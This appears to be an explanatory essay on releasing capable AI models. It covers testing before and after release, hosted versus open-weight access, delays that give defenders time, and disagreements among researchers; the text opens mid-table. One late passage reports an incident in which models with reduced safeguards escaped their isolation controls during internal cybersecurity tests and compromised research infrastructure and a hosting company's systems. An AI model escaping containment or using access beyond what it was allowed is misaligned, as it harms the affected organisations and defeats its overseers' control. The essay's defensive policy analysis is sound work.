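| Day 10 | A full test succeeds 12 times in 20 | A full test succeeds 12 times in 20 |
| Day 11 | It informs the regulator and starts work on new safeguards | It warns software makers and removes the download |
| Day 30 | With safeguards on, the attack succeeds once in 20, so it relaxes the limits | Existing copies still work, and the developer postpones its next release |

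The quick test in this example leads to a full test if at least two of the five attempts succeed. With a true success rate of 60%, this happens 91% of the time. If the scaffold made no difference, an unnecessary full test would still follow 26% of the time. That seems acceptable, since the computation for 20 attempts costs only about $1,200 at the price used earlier.

The hosted provider's result on day 30 is encouraging, but attackers may learn to get around the new safeguards, so the provider has to keep testing them. It should also check for accounts that behaved as though they were already using a similar scaffold, because someone may have built one privately months before the public version appeared.

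The open-weight model also weakens the hosted provider's response. An attacker who loses access to the hosted model can switch to the equally capable open-weight one. The restriction will still stop some people who lack the hardware or skill to run a model themselves, but it will hardly affect an organised group. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* makes the general point that restricting a model delays only people who can't get a substitute, and that sometimes those people are mostly defenders. Access for verified security staff is therefore an important part of the hosted provider's response.

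### Preparing before the weights are released

The developer of the open-weight model could do little by day 3, so its most important choices came before release, including how large a safety margin to leave. A gain of 40 percentage points would have taken any model that scored above 10% past the threshold. To be safe, the developer would have had to release a much weaker model, which would have ruled out many harmless uses.

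No finite margin can cover every technique people might invent. A developer could reasonably plan only for the period until equally dangerous models are available elsewhere, because its own model adds little risk after that. But if every developer reasons this way, releases can approach a dangerous level in small steps.

Delaying the release of the weights may be a better option. If the developer in the example had offered the model only through its own servers for the first nine months, the scaffold would have appeared while the developer could still restrict access and decide not to release the weights. A six-month delay would have ended a month before the scaffold appeared. Thinking Machines Lab also offered Inkling 2 Small through its own servers first, but planned to release the weights only a week later.

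Delay can also give selected defenders time to prepare. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* calculates the chance that they finish before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release. Let defenders finish at an average rate of *μ* per year, let attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of *λ* per year, and let the delay last *τ* years. If both are equally likely to succeed at any moment, the chance is

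*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × [1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)].

With the paper's illustrative values (*μ* = 2.5 and *λ* = 0.95), defenders take about five months on average and attackers about a year. A six-month delay then works 60% of the time, a one-year delay 70%, and an unlimited delay only 72%. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year delay works 11% of the time. Even a long delay therefore doesn't remove the need to help defenders act faster.

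The paper also compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards are best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31%, permanently controlled access in 18%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions, with controlled access best in 8% of combinations when the range is narrow and 32% when it is wide. The comparison is more useful for identifying what a developer should measure, especially how quickly attackers could find a substitute and how quickly defenders could deploy a fix.

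The remaining option is to make society harder to harm. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, proposes AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, wider rewards for people who report flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic biology. These measures work against copied models and secret scaffolds, which developers can't control. But they are slow and need many organisations to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the US government is not good at this kind of coordination. A developer also can't assume before releasing a model's weights that anyone will invest in these measures.

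### Where researchers disagree

Almost everyone in this debate supports some testing before release. They disagree about how much to rely on it and where more effort would help most.

The case for stronger testing before release is that a developer has the most control then, particularly over open weights. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to conduct such evaluations. Testing before release can be combined with later reassessment, as in *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), which set out an early plan for evaluation to begin during training and continue after deployment. But even stronger tests before release can't include techniques that nobody has invented yet.

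Goemans and colleagues want to add continuous monitoring and rules for systems, companies, AI agents and cloud hosts. This is the most direct response to capabilities discovered after release. Critics reply that many of these ideas are premature and could spread limited resources across an inefficient patchwork of rules. Goemans and colleagues accept that not all of the ideas are ready, but argue that waiting for model-based rules to fail would leave everyone unprepared. Their argument is strongest for tracking public techniques and retesting hosted models, which developers can do now, and weakest for monitoring cloud customers.

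METR is concerned that, before the public has any access to a model, thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it, or it could cause harm while the company is using it internally. METR therefore recommends testing for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use, along with better forecasting, security, transparency and protection for whistleblowers. It still considers testing before public release necessary.

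A recent incident supports METR's position. OpenAI's policy paper discloses that during internal cybersecurity tests, models with reduced safeguards escaped the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test just before public release would have been too late to prevent this. Earlier testing can't account for scaffolds that appear months after release, but several months of monitored internal use may reveal some capabilities while few people have access.

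In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence and expect highly capable models to remain widely available. In an earlier essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that efforts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading are brittle because they depend on a single point of control, and worry that governments would need ever stricter powers to maintain it. They object less to modest testing before release if it gives defenders time to prepare.

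Much of the disagreement is about how much a delay of a few months would help. In AISI's cyber tests, leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. Landolt and colleagues cite an average of about 63 days for software companies to fix a known flaw, so a delay of several months could significantly help a well-run company, but it would do much less for a hospital that can't afford to replace its old computers.
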